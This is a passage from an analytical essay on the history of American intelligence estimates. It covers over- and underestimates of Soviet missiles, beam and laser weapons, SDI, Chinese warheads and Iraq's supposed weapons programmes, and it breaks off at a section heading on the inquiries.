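Kataev's papers are one official's collection of copied documents and notes. Soviet engineers recorded a missile's maximum error, which Podvig divided by 2.3 to obtain the CEP. Their test flights covered about 6,300 kilometres, but a missile would have had to fly 8,000 to 9,000 kilometres to reach an American silo. Podvig lacked the details to correct for this difference. Errors usually grow with distance, so the missiles would probably have been less accurate in a war than in the tests. But simple models like his tend to underestimate how much damage an attacker can do, so 1991 is only an approximate date.

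The CIA's 1985 estimate of the SS-19's accuracy, made from outside the Soviet Union, nearly matches the figure Soviet officials recorded in documents for their own government. This agreement is a good reason to trust the archive.

Even the owner of a missile may not know its accuracy well. In *The U.S. Nuclear Triad*, Eleanor Chelimsky (1993) presented a Senate committee with findings on the MX from the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency. As of early 1992, the missile's estimated accuracy was based on fewer than 25 launches, some with hardware or software different from that of the missiles in service. Soviet generals would have faced similar doubts about an untried attack. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that even with an accuracy of 600 feet, there was a 5 per cent chance that the Soviets would destroy only 75 per cent of America's land-based missiles, leaving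 about 250 instead of the expected 100.

### Bombers, submarines and the worst case

The window was doubtful even if the high estimates of Soviet accuracy were correct. Submarines carried about half of America's strategic warheads, and bombers carried about half of its destructive power, measured by the area that could be devastated. In 1980 the intelligence agencies thought these two forces could destroy more than 70 per cent of the Soviet economy by value. Chelimsky told the senators that believers in the window had ignored this deterrent and the early-warning systems that would have allowed the United States to respond before its missiles were hit.

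The Congressional Budget Office noted that the United States could lose all its land-based missiles and still have enough weapons to attack Soviet conventional forces or isolated economic targets. Believers in the window of vulnerability could answer that they had always expected the submarines to survive and doubted only that a president would dare to use them against cities, but he would also have had these other choices. To risk a first strike, Soviet leaders would have had to assume that a president whose country had just suffered some 2,000 nuclear explosions would not retaliate in any of these ways.

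Chelimsky's remaining criticism was that the case for the window combined worst cases, using only the highest estimates of Soviet accuracy, explosive power and reliability. Weinberger did not deny this. David Hafemeister's *Reflections on the GAO Report on the Nuclear Triad* (1997) quotes him as saying in reply to the findings: "You should always use a worst-case analysis in this business." Pentagon officials had similarly told Gordon (1986) that their estimates were high because military intelligence erred on the side of caution, so that American forces would not be caught unprepared. Yet in February 1985 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had told Congress as fact that the best SS-18s and SS-19s could already destroy most hardened American targets. Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked on the Senate hearings, asked how Congress could know what to believe if its advisers always gave it the worst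 case.

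## Unproven weapons: Soviet beam weapons and the Strategic Defense Initiative

While the Soviet Union was testing its SS-18 and SS-19 missiles, American officials also argued about Soviet beam weapons, which nobody had seen. These weapons, also called directed-energy weapons, would destroy missiles or satellites with intense light or streams of subatomic particles. The Soviet Union funded research on them. American sensors could follow the missiles' test flights, even when analysts misjudged where the warheads would land, but there was no beam weapon to count and no test to measure. Analysts had to judge Soviet progress on beam weapons from buildings, staff numbers and scientific papers.

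### The installation near Semipalatinsk

In the mid-1970s, American satellite images showed the Soviets building a large installation about 35 miles south of Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Central Asia. The CIA called it URDF-3, short for Unidentified Research and Development Facility Three. George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, who had briefed Team B, believed the Soviets were developing a charged-particle beam weapon there, which would accelerate electrons or protons to nearly the speed of light and fire them at incoming warheads.

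Pike (1992), in *The Death-Beam Gap*, recounts that Keegan tried from 1975 to convince the rest of the intelligence community, then retired in January 1977 and went public. In May 1977, the trade journal Aviation Week (1977) reported that the Soviets were testing a device to destroy American warheads. Its editorial claimed that they had made a breakthrough that might soon produce a weapon "capable of neutralizing the entire United States ballistic missile force".

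The table, drawn from Pike's account, compares how Keegan and his supporters interpreted each piece of their evidence with the explanation that emerged when Americans toured the site in September 1992.

| What analysts observed | How believers in the beam interpreted it | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| A building 700 feet long, reportedly with concrete walls 10 feet thick | Housing for a particle accelerator and its power supply | A hall for servicing three test reactors |
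| Steel segments for underground spheres about 18 metres across | Chambers to capture energy from nuclear explosions | Tanks for liquid hydrogen |
| Tank cars carrying liquid hydrogen | A supply for equipment in the beam's tubes | Deliveries to the tanks |
| Five rings of sensors around the building | Instruments for tracking the beam | Radiation monitors |
| Large hydrogen flames | Tests of the beam | Exhaust from reactors on test |

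The Soviets were developing a nuclear rocket, in which a reactor heats hydrogen and expels it to produce thrust. Keegan's observations were mostly accurate, but all of them fitted a rocket as well as a weapon. Pike found no sign that anyone had suggested the rocket explanation at the time.

An invented example shows how much a missing explanation can matter. Suppose an analyst starts with a 1 per cent chance that a site is for a beam weapon and a 99 per cent chance that it is for something ordinary. He then finds five independent clues, each five times as likely at a beam-weapon site as at an ordinary one, so he should now be about 97 per cent sure of the weapon. A colleague then points out that the site might be for nuclear rockets, which he also gives a 1 per cent starting chance, and that a rocket site would produce each clue as often as a beam-weapon site. The chance of a beam weapon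 falls to 49 per cent, even though there is no new evidence from the site. More clues of the same kind would not show which of the two it is, because they would support both explanations equally.

The analysts had some excuse, because the United States had already ended its own nuclear rocket programme and the Soviets had no obvious use for such an engine. The Soviets also scheduled reactor tests for times when American satellites could not photograph them. Pike adds that the suspicion of beam research was partly justified, since Soviet scientists also used one reactor built for rocket work to test ideas for reactor-powered lasers.

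### Objections from physics

Physicists doubted the weapon for reasons that applied whatever the building contained. Particles with the same electric charge repel one another, so a beam of them tends to spread. The Earth's magnetic field also bends their path. The radius of the curve in metres is roughly the particle's momentum in GeV/c divided by 0.3 times the field strength in teslas. For electrons at one GeV (a billion electronvolts) in a typical field of 0.00005 teslas, the radius is about 67 kilometres. A beam crossing that field at right angles would drift about 190 metres off course in 5 kilometres, and over hundreds of kilometres it would curve away from its target. Higher energies would straighten the path, but the gunner would still have to know the field along it very precisely.

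Air causes more trouble because it scatters the particles. Electrically neutral particles would fly straight in space, but the atmosphere would stop them from reaching missiles at lower altitudes. In a secret NIE on Soviet space programmes, the Director of Central Intelligence (1985) judged that a charged beam might travel at least a few kilometres through air, although nobody had verified the physical principle. The Director also judged that the Soviets were at least 10 to 15 years from testing a long-range prototype on the ground. Eight years after the magazine announced a breakthrough, the agencies were still unsure whether the beam would work.

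Believers thought that the physicists were generalising from their own failure. *Beam Weapon Reversal*, a column on the website of the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, makes this accusation against scientists from the Livermore weapons laboratory, claiming that they had tried to build a beam and failed. The accusation resembles Team B's complaint about mirror-imaging. It would have been a good answer if the obstacles had been money or organisation, but magnetic fields would bend a Soviet electron beam as much as an American one.

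President Carter, his Defense Secretary Harold Brown and the CIA all denied that the Soviets had made a breakthrough. Daniel Graham, the former Defense Intelligence Agency chief who had sat on Team B, also rejected Keegan's analysis, though he was hardly inclined to play down Soviet strength. He allowed that a single worst-case assumption could turn out to be true, but thought that a conclusion built on many of them never would. Graham was right that stacking worst cases is an error, though "never" is too strong.

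Pike ranks the misidentification among the major intelligence failures of the Cold War. The failure lay mainly with Air Force intelligence, since the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency did not accept Keegan's conclusion. His claim was threat inflation because it went well beyond the evidence, though nothing suggests that he doubted it. According to Pike, the uproar helped the Carter administration expand research on directed energy. Between 1978 and 1980 the Pentagon began work on a chemical laser, large optics and a system for aiming the laser, and these projects later formed the basis of the Strategic Defense Initiative.

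### The lasers at Sary Shagan

Attention then moved from particle beams at Semipalatinsk to lasers at Sary Shagan, a missile defence test range near Lake Balkhash. In *Laser Weapons and Particle Beams*, another column on Schlafly's site, an unnamed defence official says that new intelligence about Sary Shagan "pretty well vindicates George". But Keegan had predicted a particle beam weapon at Semipalatinsk, so the new intelligence could support only a very general version of his claim, that the Soviets were working on beams of some kind.

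The 1985 edition of *Soviet Military Power*, a Pentagon booklet for the public, said that the Soviets already had ground-based lasers that could interfere with American satellites. It added that the Soviet laser programme was much larger than the American one and employed more than 10,000 scientists and engineers.

According to the secret NIE of December 1985, analysts had estimated from published literature that the number of people involved in Soviet laser research, development or testing more than doubled during the 1970s, to about 10,000. They wrote that only some of this work could be applied to high-energy weapons. They also calculated that a laser weapon programme of that size would cost about $1 billion a year in the United States. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the administration had used both figures in a brochure that October. The administration was thus using a count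 of everyone working on lasers to measure Soviet progress towards a weapon, although large staffs can work for years on something that fails.

The agencies thought that two facilities at Sary Shagan had lasers that could potentially attack satellites. The analysts knew little about one of them, and their estimates of what it could do varied widely with their assumptions. It might damage a satellite's structure up to an altitude of between 100 and 400 kilometres, and vulnerable components up to between 500 and 3,000 kilometres.

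U.S. intelligence agencies tried to work out what the Soviets were building on a mountain near Dushanbe. Most thought a directed-energy weapon fitted the evidence best, but the intelligence chiefs of the State Department and the Army considered the evidence insufficient to judge. The site turned out to be Okno, a station that tracks satellites with telescopes. A laser weapon and a tracking station both need clear mountain air and good optics, so they were hard to tell apart in overhead photographs.

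### What the visitors found in 1989

In July 1989 a group of Americans, including physicists and members of Congress, toured a laser facility at Sary Shagan. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that favoured arms control, had organised the trip with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. *Sary Shagan and Kyshtym* (Cochran, Paine and von Hippel, 1989) records what the visitors saw and what their hosts told them.

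One system combined 19 ruby lasers with an average power of 5 watts each. The other was a carbon dioxide laser with an output of 20 kilowatts, but only 1 or 2 kilowatts reached the device that pointed the beam. The computers dated from the 1960s and read punch cards. The operators had tracked aircraft up to 60 or 70 kilometres away, but had never managed to track a satellite continuously, even one fitted with a reflector to make tracking easier.

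The visitors' figures allow a rough check. The carbon dioxide beam was less than 30 centimetres wide when it left the building and had a wavelength of 10.6 micrometres. Even with perfect optics and no losses in the air, diffraction would spread it into a circle about 26 metres across at a distance of 300 kilometres. Two kilowatts spread over that circle would deliver about 4 watts per square metre to a satellite, compared with about 1,360 from sunlight. The beam might still impair a sensitive instrument pointed straight at it, but it could not burn through the satellite's structure.

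The visiting scientists said that the laser would need to be about 1,000 times more powerful to damage a satellite. The Pentagon did not accept this. Its analysts watched the group's videotape and concluded that it "just confirms what we have been saying", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet 'Star Wars' Laser Facility Still Poses Threat, Pentagon Says* (1989). Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, objected that the visitors had taken a snapshot of one part of a much larger military capability.

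Gaffney had a point about the rest of the programme. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Laser Facility Seen As No Threat* (1989) reported that the Soviets refused to discuss their laser research elsewhere or open it to inspection, and that they admitted the site had begun as a weapons project. But the Pentagon had made a specific claim about lasers at Sary Shagan. The claim was wrong if the visitors had seen the facility the Pentagon meant; otherwise, the Pentagon needed to say which other laser there could do the damage. The Pentagon treated the visit as confirmation, which left no obvious way for an inspection to count against its claim.

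The visitors learned that the facility was for research on laser radar, but Soviet defence officials had described one of its lasers as a mock-up of a guidance system for laser weapons. They did so in an undated *Reference Note on the proposal of comrade Y. P. Velikhov*, written when the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov first suggested inviting foreigners. They thought any specialist would see that the laser was not a measuring device. They also mentioned plans for a newer experimental module at the range by 1991. The American analysts were therefore right to suspect military research, but they credited the facility with far more power than it had.

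The officials opposed the visit because they feared that old equipment would make the Soviet Union look either backward or dishonest, since Americans would suspect that the good lasers were hidden elsewhere. They also found it "absolutely unclear why we have to prove our lack of means" to counter the American programme. Like Khrushchev with his missiles, they saw some value in a rival's exaggerated fears. Knowing this would give an American analyst even less reason to take Soviet secrecy as a sign of a working weapon.

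The most ambitious Soviet laser had already failed. The visitors found a huge, unfinished underground room from the 1970s, intended for a high-powered laser that would have been powered by explosions. Podvig reports in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* that the Soviet Union ended Terra-3, its main effort to shoot down warheads with lasers, in 1978 because it had not reached the necessary performance. The empty structures remained, and American officials kept asking about them.

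The agencies' forecasts of space-based lasers had a poor record for a similar reason. In the 1985 estimate, most of them gave a 40 to 60 per cent chance that the Soviets would test a prototype against satellites in low orbit in the early 1990s. The State Department's intelligence chief thought the chance was low and pointed out that for years the agencies had predicted such tests much earlier than later developments justified. Photographs can show that a missile forecast was wrong, as they did in 1961, but when a forecast laser does not appear, analysts can conclude that the research is taking longer and choose a later date.

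### The case for the Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence that would destroy Soviet missiles before they reached the United States. The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as Star Wars. Supporters commonly cited alleged Soviet progress as a reason to fund it. One Department of Defense report to Congress on SDI included nearly 20 pages on Soviet strategic defences.

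Some of the argument was sound. The Soviet Union had the world's only operational missile defence, around Moscow, and was improving it. It had also built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, which violated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Americans who toured the radar in 1988 agreed that it broke the treaty, but judged that it could only give early warning and could not direct a missile defence.

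Officials often left out the qualifications in their evidence about lasers. In the 1985 booklet, the Pentagon wrote that the Soviets were unlikely to deploy a laser defence against missiles before 2000, but could have one ready by the early to middle 1990s if they skipped some tests and accepted a significant risk of failure. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Seeking ‘Star Wars’ Monopoly, Weinberger Says* opened with the early date but not the conditions. Defense Secretary Weinberger was then presenting the booklet and arguing that Moscow wanted to stop American research so that it could keep a monopoly.

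Comparisons of spending were also misleading. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Puts Soviet ‘Star Wars’ Cost at $150 Billion* reported that Kenneth Adelman, the head of the US arms control agency, said the Soviet programme had so far cost $150 billion, 10 to 15 times the American effort. His description of the programme included the Moscow interceptors as well as lasers, so the total was poor evidence of whether Soviet scientists were close to building a laser that could destroy a missile.

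In a memorandum filed as the CIA's *Unclassified Statement on Soviet Strategic Defense*, an official complained that Reagan had done little more than cite the Krasnoyarsk radar in a speech of 13 October, although much more declassified material was available. The radar was probably Reagan's best evidence, because satellites could photograph it and engineers could see which way it faced.

Nobody knows how much money these claims brought in. Frank von Hippel, one of the physicists who visited Sary Shagan, guessed that SDI's managers "probably got an extra $10 billion because of this place" (*Americans Tour Soviet Military Laser Complex*, Los Angeles Times). That seems high, since the programme also had the support of a popular president and many contractors.

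### American claims for American weapons

American scientists also exaggerated what their own side could build. The most extreme case was the X-ray laser, in which a nuclear bomb exploding in space would drive beams of X-rays out of a set of thin rods in the instant before it destroyed them. Edward Teller, a founder of the Livermore laboratory, told the president's science adviser in 1983 that the device was entering its engineering phase, but the laboratory never turned it into a weapon. Roy Woodruff, who ran weapons development there, thought Teller had badly overstated the results. He tried to have the account corrected and gave up his post in 1985.

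The American Physical Society, the main professional body for physicists in the United States, assembled a group of experts with access to secret research. In 1987 the group reported that most of the crucial components of a directed-energy defence needed to improve by several orders of magnitude, and that these improvements had to work together. It did not call such a defence impossible, but estimated that even in the best circumstances, it would take at least a decade of intensive research to make an informed decision about whether the defence would be effective and survive attack. The group could examine the American lasers it was judging, while analysts judging Soviet lasers from photographs and journals had much less evidence.

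The United States spent about $30 billion on SDI in its first decade without deploying a defence. Podvig (2013) writes that the programme never produced anything resembling a workable system. Some of the research contributed to later interceptors, which destroy a warhead by colliding with it instead of using a beam.

In June 1984, after three failures, an Army interceptor hit a dummy warhead over the Pacific. Former officials later told reporters that the programme had rigged the test to mislead the Soviet Union and had also misled Congress. The General Accounting Office reported in 1994 that the Pentagon had planned a deception, in which explosives on the target would simulate a hit if the interceptor passed close by. In the early tests the interceptor missed by too much for this to work, and the auditors found no evidence that the scheme had affected the successful test. They did find that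 the Army had made the target easier to see by heating it and turning it side-on. The hit was therefore real, but it was weaker evidence of how the interceptor would perform in a war than it appeared. Had the deception worked, it would have given Soviet analysts a false reason to overestimate American defences.

### How Moscow judged the programme

Soviet leaders at first saw SDI as a threat. They assumed it was meant to stop the few Soviet missiles left after an American first strike, which it might do even if it could not stop a full-scale attack. American agencies had reasoned the same way about Soviet defences, judging in an NIE on Soviet nuclear forces, quoted by Podvig, that Moscow would value its missile defence for reducing the effect of a weakened American retaliation.

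Soviet scientists were more sceptical about the technology, and their own failures gave them reason to be. Soon after Reagan's speech, Soviet industrial officials set up a commission under Velikhov to assess directed-energy weapons. It concluded that even prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. Podvig reconstructs this history from the papers of the Communist Party adviser Vitalii Kataev, which also contain the missile accuracies.

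Soviet weapons designers used the American programme to promote their own. In July 1985 they won approval for two large research packages, one mainly on ground-based missile defence and the other on weapons in space. The official aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the Soviet Union needed to deploy a defence. Most of the projects already existed. The second package included the Mir space station and nearly all the other satellites and launchers then in development, probably because a connection with SDI made their funding more secure. An American analyst who added up that package's budget would have greatly overestimated Soviet spending on space weapons.

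Skif, a laser designed to attack satellites from orbit, was among the most advanced of these projects. The Soviets started it in 1976 but still had no suitable laser in 1984, so they decided to launch a demonstration spacecraft with a different one. In 1985 the government demanded an earlier flight, which meant launching a mock-up. By early 1987 Soviet leaders were worried that the launch would hurt arms negotiations, and officials cancelled the experiments that resembled weapon tests. The spacecraft took off on 15 May, but a software error kept it from reaching orbit. Work on its successor had stopped by September.

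The American agencies were right that the Soviets had a space laser project and that it began in the mid-1970s. They were also right about an airborne laser. Soviet engineers had tested one of about a megawatt on a transport aircraft, far more powerful than anything the visitors saw at Sary Shagan. The usual mistake was to assume that a project would produce a working weapon about when its designers hoped.

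Soviet engineers eventually found it easier to counter a missile defence than to build a similar one. In 1987 they presented plans for missiles whose engines would burn for less time, giving space weapons less chance to attack them, and for missiles that would rotate so that a laser could not keep heating one spot. One design would have given an SS-18 eight separate second stages, so that the defence would face many targets early in the flight. Other projects would have attacked American satellites. Most of the measures used proven technology and were relatively cheap. The Soviets kept the missile measures as contingency plans and did not deploy them, since the United States had no such defence.

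### Did SDI force Soviet concessions?

Some supporters of SDI argue that it forced Moscow to make concessions by confronting it with a technological race it could not afford. Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, makes a milder claim. According to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, he has always felt SDI played some role in the end of the Cold War, although a true defence never came into being.

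The Reykjavik summit in October 1986 is the best evidence for this view. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in offensive weapons if the United States would limit SDI, which suggests the programme gave Washington something to bargain with. But Reagan refused, and Gorbachev withdrew the offer. A year later the Soviet Union dropped its objections to SDI and signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles.

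Podvig argues that Moscow could drop them because its engineers now had a convincing plan to defeat an American defence. The plans came a few months before the policy change, which fits his explanation. He also finds no sign that SDI added much to the burden on the Soviet economy, since the most expensive projects were older and most of the others existed only on paper. In his view, SDI delayed disarmament by making Soviet leaders reluctant to reduce their missiles.

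Podvig's evidence is strongest against the claim that the Soviet Union exhausted itself trying to match SDI. It is weaker on what Gorbachev and his colleagues privately feared, because Kataev's papers come mainly from the officials who managed the defence industry. Podvig also reports that the political leaders doubted they could restrain that industry if the American programme continued. This gave them a reason to seek an agreement even if they thought the American lasers would never work. SDI may therefore have influenced them without forcing them to give up anything they wanted to keep.

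Some Soviet responses to the Strategic Defense Initiative outlasted the programme. In 1987 designers proposed a warhead that would glide through the atmosphere to evade missile defences. The Soviet Union flew it twice in 1990, and Russia tested it again in 2004, this time presenting it as a response to a newer American missile defence.

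## When estimates were too low, and the overcorrection on Iraq

Almost every estimate discussed so far was too high, but American agencies also missed large Soviet forces, sometimes in the same years as the famous overestimates. They underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War of 1991, and in 2002 they reported one that did not exist.

### Missiles aimed at Europe

Garthoff lists several American underestimates from the 1950s besides those of medium bombers and the size of the Soviet army. In the middle of the decade, the agencies underestimated the growth of Soviet military spending, the amount of uranium available to the Soviets, and their production of uranium-235, the form used in bombs.

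The agencies made a larger error about missiles that could reach Europe and Asia but not the United States. In February 1960 they thought the Soviet Union wanted 250 launchers for these missiles. They raised the expected total to 275–300 in June 1961, 350–450 that September, and 550–650 in July 1962, when continuing construction had made the earlier figures untenable. The force reached 709 launchers in 1964.

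Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, pointed out that this underestimate almost cancelled out the overestimate behind the missile gap. The forecasts of February 1960 add up to between 600 and 700 land-based launchers of all ranges by mid-1963. At that date the Soviets had 91 intercontinental launchers and more than 600 of shorter range. The agencies therefore forecast the total fairly well, but expected far too many of the missiles to be aimed at America.

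Both errors came from the assumption behind the bomber forecasts that Soviet planners cared most about being able to attack the United States. In 1963 the agencies admitted they had trouble understanding why Moscow gave such priority to forces for "peripheral" areas. Soviet leaders hardly thought of these areas as peripheral, because they included the bases from which NATO aircraft could attack the Soviet Union.

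### Wohlstetter's 51 predictions

Wohlstetter tested the common claim that the United States invariably overestimated Soviet forces. He took long-term predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers from the Secretary of Defense's annual statements to Congress, starting in 1962, and compared them with what the United States later counted, up to mid-1972. In a second article, Wohlstetter (1974) explained that the 51 predictions all covered deployments that had not yet visibly started. Most gave a low and a high figure, so he also calculated the midpoint.

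| Soviet weapon | Predictions | Midpoint too high | High figure too high | Average midpoint as a share of the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | 11 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Submarine missiles | 15 | 1 | 3 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 2 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 77% |

The percentages make the missile forecasts look better than they were, because many of the launchers already existed or were under construction when the Secretary made his prediction. Wohlstetter therefore made a rough comparison of new launchers alone and found that the Soviets added about three times as many intercontinental missiles as the midpoint forecast, and about twice as many submarine missiles.

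McNamara, who made many of these predictions, was resisting the armed services' demands for more weapons, so he had a reason to project low. But the secret National Intelligence Estimates were also too low. In 1964 the agencies forecast between 400 and 700 Soviet intercontinental launchers by mid-1970, but Garthoff gives the actual number as 1,371. Even Air Force intelligence, which usually gave the highest figure, expected no more than 900. In 1966 the agencies forecast between 800 and 1,200 for mid-1976, when the Soviets had 1,601.

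According to the Wilson Center, people in the Johnson administration and the intelligence agencies already saw problems with these estimates in the mid-1960s. The estimates assumed that Moscow wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. Wohlstetter, like Team B two years later, thought the estimators were projecting American ideas onto Moscow. Some American strategists believed that about 200 missiles could destroy an enemy's main cities, and the Soviet force had reached roughly that size in 1964. Many people, including McNamara, then suggested that Moscow did not intend to catch up.

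### Replies to Wohlstetter

Opponents of high military spending claimed the opposite. An article in The New York Review of Books, written during the debates over the SALT arms treaties, argued that the Soviet threat had very seldom exceeded the worst-case estimate. Wohlstetter's figures contradict this for missiles and bombers, since Soviet forces reached or passed the Secretary's high figure in 42 of the 51 cases. But Wohlstetter counted only offensive weapons, and the article gave missile defence as an example. In the late 1960s the agencies thought the Soviets might deploy as many as 7,000 interceptor launchers. The Soviets had deployed only the system around Moscow when treaties limited each side to 100 launchers.

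One reply, from the former defence official Paul C. Warnke, did not dispute the figures. *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019), written by his grandson, recounts that he compared the two superpowers to "apes on a treadmill". He argued that a lead in nuclear weapons brought neither side any military or political gain, so the United States should stop some of its own programmes and see whether Moscow responded with similar restraint. If he was right, underestimating the Soviet arsenal did little harm. But his argument concerns what the United States should have done about Soviet missiles, and does not support the claim that American forecasts of their number were always too high.

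A better objection is that the 51 predictions were not independent tests. If they had been, and each had been as likely to be too high as too low, the chance of two or fewer high midpoints would have been less than one in a trillion. But the 11 predictions for intercontinental missiles all concerned the same build-up, and one wrong belief about Soviet aims could have spoiled them all. If the evidence amounts to only four independent tests, one for each type of weapon, unbiased forecasters would be too low on all four about once in 16 times. Wohlstetter also started in 1962, just after the missile gap. His evidence refutes the word "invariably" but cannot show that underestimates were the rule, and he did not claim that it could. In his view, officials "sometimes overestimate, and sometimes underestimate, and sometimes even get it right".

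### Back to overestimates

The estimates soon became too high instead. In 1989 the CIA reviewed its forecasts of Soviet intercontinental forces and found that every NIE from 1974 to 1986 had substantially overestimated how fast the Soviets would replace old weapons with new ones. In 1975, for example, the agencies expected the Soviets to replace over 90 per cent of their missiles and bombers within ten years, but the actual figure was less than 60 per cent. Of 17 weapon systems the agencies had expected to enter service since 1970, ten arrived later than forecast, six on time and one early.

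Forecasts of the total number of Soviet warheads were nevertheless accurate in the mid-1970s, because two mistakes cancelled out. The agencies expected new missiles to arrive too quickly, but they predicted only about half as many warheads on submarine missiles as the Soviets eventually put on them. An earlier CIA review, from 1976, had also found opposite errors in forecasts of the threat to America's Minuteman missiles. The agencies had expected Soviet missiles to become highly accurate too soon, but had underestimated the number of Soviet warheads and the weight that the missiles could carry.

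Wohlstetter thought a publicly exposed error encouraged forecasters to swing to the opposite extreme. He believed the missile gap was one such swing, because in 1957 the Soviets had tested their first intercontinental missile earlier than the agencies expected. Garthoff similarly holds that the low forecasts of the 1960s heightened American concern in the 1970s.

The CIA's review suggests a simpler explanation. Analysts used the rapid build-up of the late 1960s as a guide to later deployments, but the Soviets never built so quickly again. Forecasters who expect recent trends to continue will estimate too low before a build-up and too high after it. The Soviet record therefore fits both this explanation and an attempt to make up for earlier underestimates.

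### Soviet biological weapons and Chinese warheads

The Soviet Union signed a 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme to make them. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to be developing medicines and vaccines. American officials suspected a violation, especially after anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. But they did not understand the size of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, moved to the United States in 1992 and said the programme had employed tens of thousands of people.

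Defectors may exaggerate, and outsiders never verified everything Alibek said, but President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Analysts could not tell from overhead photographs whether equipment was for growing vaccine strains or weapons, just as they could not tell Keegan's supposed beam weapon from a nuclear rocket. They mistook the rocket for a weapon but missed most of the biological programme, so estimates of capabilities that are hard to observe can be too low as well as too high.

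More recently, the Pentagon underestimated the pace of China's nuclear build-up. Its 2020 annual report on the Chinese military put the country's stockpile in the low 200s of warheads and projected that it would at least double within a decade. The stockpile had passed 400 by the 2022 report and 600 by the middle of 2024. The forecast was literally true because it said "at least", but a planner who prepared for about 400 warheads in 2030 would have been wrong within two or three years.

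In 2021 the Pentagon raised its projection of China's nuclear stockpile to at least 1,000 warheads by 2030. Its latest annual report, from December 2025, kept that figure but said production had slowed and the stockpile had stayed in the low 600s through 2024. To reach 1,000 by 2030, China would therefore need to add roughly 60 to 80 warheads a year, fewer than the 100 or so it seemed to be adding between 2022 and 2024. It will take several years to learn whether the 2021 projection is too high, and even then it will be compared with another estimate, because satellites can photograph China's new missile silos but cannot count the warheads in storage.

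### What analysts learned from Iraq in 1991

Before the Gulf War, American analysts generally thought Iraq was several years away from a nuclear weapon. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, international inspectors found a larger and more advanced programme than the analysts had described. Iraqi scientists had been enriching uranium with electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Western analysts had not expected anyone to revive it, and American bombers had missed important sites because the analysts did not know what they were for. According to some later assessments, Iraq had been within a year or two of its first bomb.

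Iraq also hid its biological weapons from inspectors until 1995. Analysts reasonably concluded that Saddam Hussein's government was skilled at concealment and that a failure to find weapons did not prove there were none. The danger was in treating that failure as evidence of successful concealment, as Team B had done with Soviet submarine detection, although in Iraq's case analysts knew that the government had hidden weapons before.

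Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991, but it did so secretly and kept poor records, so it could not easily prove they were gone. Saddam also wanted Iran to remain unsure whether he still had them. When the inspectors left at the end of 1998, American analysts lost their best source of new information and came to rely heavily on what they already believed.

In September 2002, as Congress prepared to vote on a war with Iraq, senators asked for an NIE on Iraqi weapons. The agencies finished it in about three weeks. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They also judged, over the dissent of the State Department's intelligence bureau, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade if nobody stopped it. The American-led Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found no stockpiles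 of chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear programme.

### The aluminium tubes

The most important physical evidence for a nuclear programme was a set of aluminium tubes. In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of them, made from a strong alloy whose export to Iraq was restricted. A CIA analyst concluded that they were for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed.

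Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy disagreed. The tubes' narrow diameter and thick walls made them poorly suited to centrifuges, and Iraq's centrifuge designs from before 1991 had used other materials. The specialists also found that Iraq had long made artillery rocket bodies from tubes of the same alloy and dimensions, 81 millimetres across.

The CIA replied that Iraq was demanding finer tolerances and paying higher prices than rockets required. The tolerances and prices were puzzling, but they could have had ordinary causes, such as engineers copying an old specification too strictly. They also didn't explain why tubes meant for centrifuges would match an Iraqi rocket so exactly.

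Most agencies sided with the CIA in the NIE. The Energy Department dissented on the tubes but still agreed, based on other evidence, that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme, which made its dissent easier to overlook. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected both claims. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the tubes were most likely for rockets.

By the evidence-based definition, the claim about the tubes was inflated. The government's leading centrifuge experts had given a better explanation a year before the estimate, and the agencies that outvoted them knew less about centrifuges.

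### Curveball

The evidence for biological weapons came mainly from an Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. In 2000 and 2001 he told German intelligence officers that Iraq was making biological agents in laboratories mounted on trucks. The Americans gave him the code name Curveball. The US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated about a hundred reports of his claims, but the Germans would not let the Americans question him. An American official who met him briefly in 2000 came away doubting his reliability.

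Reports of mobile laboratories fitted what analysts already believed, because such laboratories would explain why nobody could find fixed ones. When satellite photographs showed a wall where Curveball had described trucks driving in and out of a building, analysts suggested that the wall might be temporary or a deliberate deception. Three other sources seemed to support his account. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already concluded that one of them was a fabricator, but his information still appeared in the NIE.

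Earlier estimates had been more cautious, but in October 2002 the agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile laboratories to the United Nations Security Council. The official who had met Curveball read a draft of the speech and objected. A senior officer on the CIA's Iraq task force replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said.

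CIA officers finally questioned Curveball in March 2004 and concluded that he had made up his story. The agency withdrew his reports two months later, and in 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had lied.

### What the inquiries concluded

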